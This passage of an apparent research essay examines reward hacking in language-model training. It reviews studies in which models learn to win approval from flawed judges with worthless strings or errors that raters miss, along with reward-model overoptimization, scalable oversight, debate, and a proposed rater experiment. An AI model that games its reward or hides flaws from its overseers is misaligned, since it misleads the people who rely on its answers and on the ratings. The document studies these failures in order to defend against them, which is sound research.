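The training method explains much of this. It scores each answer relative to the others in a group of eight, and an approved answer receives a push of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge approves. The push is about 2.5 if the worthless string is the only approved answer, but about 0.5 if the judge approves six of the eight. Training therefore rewards a trick most where correct answers are rare, even if the model can sometimes find one.

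The model did not always exploit the flaw that the judge overlooked most often first. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, it first exploited the string with the highest product of how often the model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that string in only six runs. The model's own frequency matters because even an undetectable error earns no reward if the model never makes it. In some runs, a string that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. The illustrative model behaves similarly under three-minute checks, where subtle flaws lead at first and invisible ones overtake them by the eighth round.

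A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted how easily the model could exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate and a related one 93.3%, yet the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the worthless strings more often. A company that chose its raters by average accuracy could likewise end up with raters who are easier to exploit, although human raters would notice these particular strings at once.

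### Training against better and worse judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the quality of the judge more directly. Two small models learned to solve school math problems, with a judge that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it rejected about 20% of correct answers at the start, so the initial differences in misses reflect sensitivity rather than leniency. These are the results for the smaller model, which began with 33% of its answers correct:

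| Source of the reward | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate late in training | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Known correct answers | – | – | 32% |

The best judge prevented the loss of accuracy that the weaker ones caused, but its own miss rate still tripled. It accepted one answer that, after several correct steps, gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. A person could find that error in seconds, so a flaw that one judge misses is not necessarily hard for another to find.

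No judge clearly improved the model's accuracy, but neither did grading against the known answers, so this model may have had little to gain. The larger model did gain about five percentage points when Wang rewarded only correct answers, but under the best judge it finished with the same accuracy it started with. The models were small and the runs few, but the results suggest that a rater can be good enough to prevent harm without being good enough to improve the model's accuracy.

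Judges that reason before giving a verdict are the nearest equivalent to raters with more time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. Models trained against reasoning judges also received higher scores over time from a larger judge that the study treated as the gold standard. This is encouraging evidence for slower rating, but the gold standard was another language model. Most of the improvement came after 700 to 1,000 training steps, when the models had probably found effective ways to earn high rewards. They may have learned to write better answers, or answers with flaws that both judges overlook.

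### When the labels are never wrong

Even if raters made no mistakes, the reward model would still have to generalize from their judgments to answers they never saw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) isolated this problem by replacing human raters with a large reward model. Its scores were defined as the truth, so the 90,000 training labels it produced contained no errors. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

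The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward models' scores kept rising. When the system wrote n answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline less severe.

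Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary random noise would slow the gain in true score but not reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to unusual answers, on which the reward model's learned rules no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding extra length that no longer helps. So even flawless experts would not remove the reward for hidden errors unless the developer also had a good reward model and stopped optimizing in time. The experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Rater skill and time affect that mismatch, which occurs alongside reward model errors in ordinary training.

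Collecting fresh ratings during training should help, because raters then see the new kinds of answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of fresh labels add βd × log k to the final true score of a model trained by reinforcement learning. But if raters can't find the new flaws, they will confirm the reward model's mistake in each round.

A developer might instead buy many more cheap ratings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best attainable true score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which raises that square root by 40%. The trend held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the labels again came from the model that defined the true score, so the study did not include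 errors that raters share, which extra ratings cannot average out.

### When the model knows more than the expert

An expert's knowledge raises λ only for errors within that knowledge. As models improve, their remaining errors may lie further outside it, as the GPQA scores above the experts' level suggest. To find 90% of a given kind of flaw, a rater needs about 2.3/λ minutes, which is 46 minutes for the subtle flaws in the illustrative model. If λ falls to a tenth of its value, the rater needs almost eight hours. Hiring may not keep up with such an increase. Naito calculates that if total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, though the growth rate is an assumption.

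The formula may even overstate the benefit of more time, since under it a longer check never hurts. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, non-experts grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them. The same could happen to an expert checking answers that go beyond their own knowledge. The expert might also reject correct answers that conflict with an outdated belief, and training would then teach the model to repeat that belief.

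Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap in general ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Language models played both roles in four games. At a fairly large gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight was about half in a debate game and roughly one in ten in the other three, one of which involved finding a fault deliberately hidden in a program. Stronger judges did better in debates, but stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In the programming game, stronger checkers did little better. Better raters may help more on some tasks than on others. However, the overseen models were told to defeat the overseer, unlike a model in ordinary training.

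Wang's results suggest that how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones matters, as well as the gap between judge and model. One judge was worse at this than a second judge and was fooled 3.5 times sooner during training, even though it had a larger advantage over the model it supervised than the second judge had over a stronger model. With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not formally separate the effects of the two factors.

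Raters who know less than the model may need others to point out its errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems and supervised a model that soon did better. The study counted a decline in the judge's accuracy during training as reward hacking, and it reports that training two copies of the model to debate reduced this decline. AI critics serve a similar purpose for human raters. Both methods try to point out flaws that raters would otherwise miss, so that the raters can check them.

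### An experiment that could decide the question

No published study appears to have trained models on ratings from people with different levels of skill and different amounts of time, then slowly checked the resulting models' answers. Researchers could do this by having four groups rate the same set of model answers. Two groups would be crowdworkers and two would be domain experts, with one group of each given 3 minutes per answer and the other given 30. Within each group, answers would be randomly assigned to raters. The researchers would train one reward model on each group's ratings and a fifth on gold labels, giving all five access to whatever material the raters could consult. They would then train copies of the same language model against each reward model, using the same amount of optimization and repeating each run several times.

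The ratings would be affordable for a large developer. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on 8,525 individual judgments. At $20 an hour for crowdworkers and $105 for experts, four sets of that size would cost:

| Raters | 3 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $8,525 | $85,250 |
| Domain experts | $44,756 | $447,563 |

The total is about $586,000, excluding gold labels and computing. Since slow expert ratings cost over 50 times as much as hurried crowdworker ratings, a further run could spend the same $447,563 on hurried ratings alone. This would test whether better ratings are worth more than a larger number of them.

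The experiment needs slow gold labels, and experts' opinions may not be enough to supply them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated answers about mental health, and their agreement on how the answers handled boundaries was only 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment should therefore use tasks with an independent standard, such as programs with thorough hidden tests or questions about a long text. Several specialists would check the trained models' answers against the tests or the text, with no time limit, and record how long each flaw took to find.

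The researchers should also sort the questions beforehand by how often the untrained model answers them correctly. If better rating makes correctness the most reliable way to win approval, the share of flawed answers should fall as raters gain skill and time, approaching the share after training on gold labels. If training mainly selects for flaws that raters cannot see, that share should differ little between the four groups, but the flaws should take longest to find in the model trained on slow experts' ratings. Under the illustrative model, the first outcome should occur on questions the untrained model can sometimes answer, and the second on questions it cannot. A developer could not distinguish these outcomes by measuring only the experts' approval, which would rise in both.
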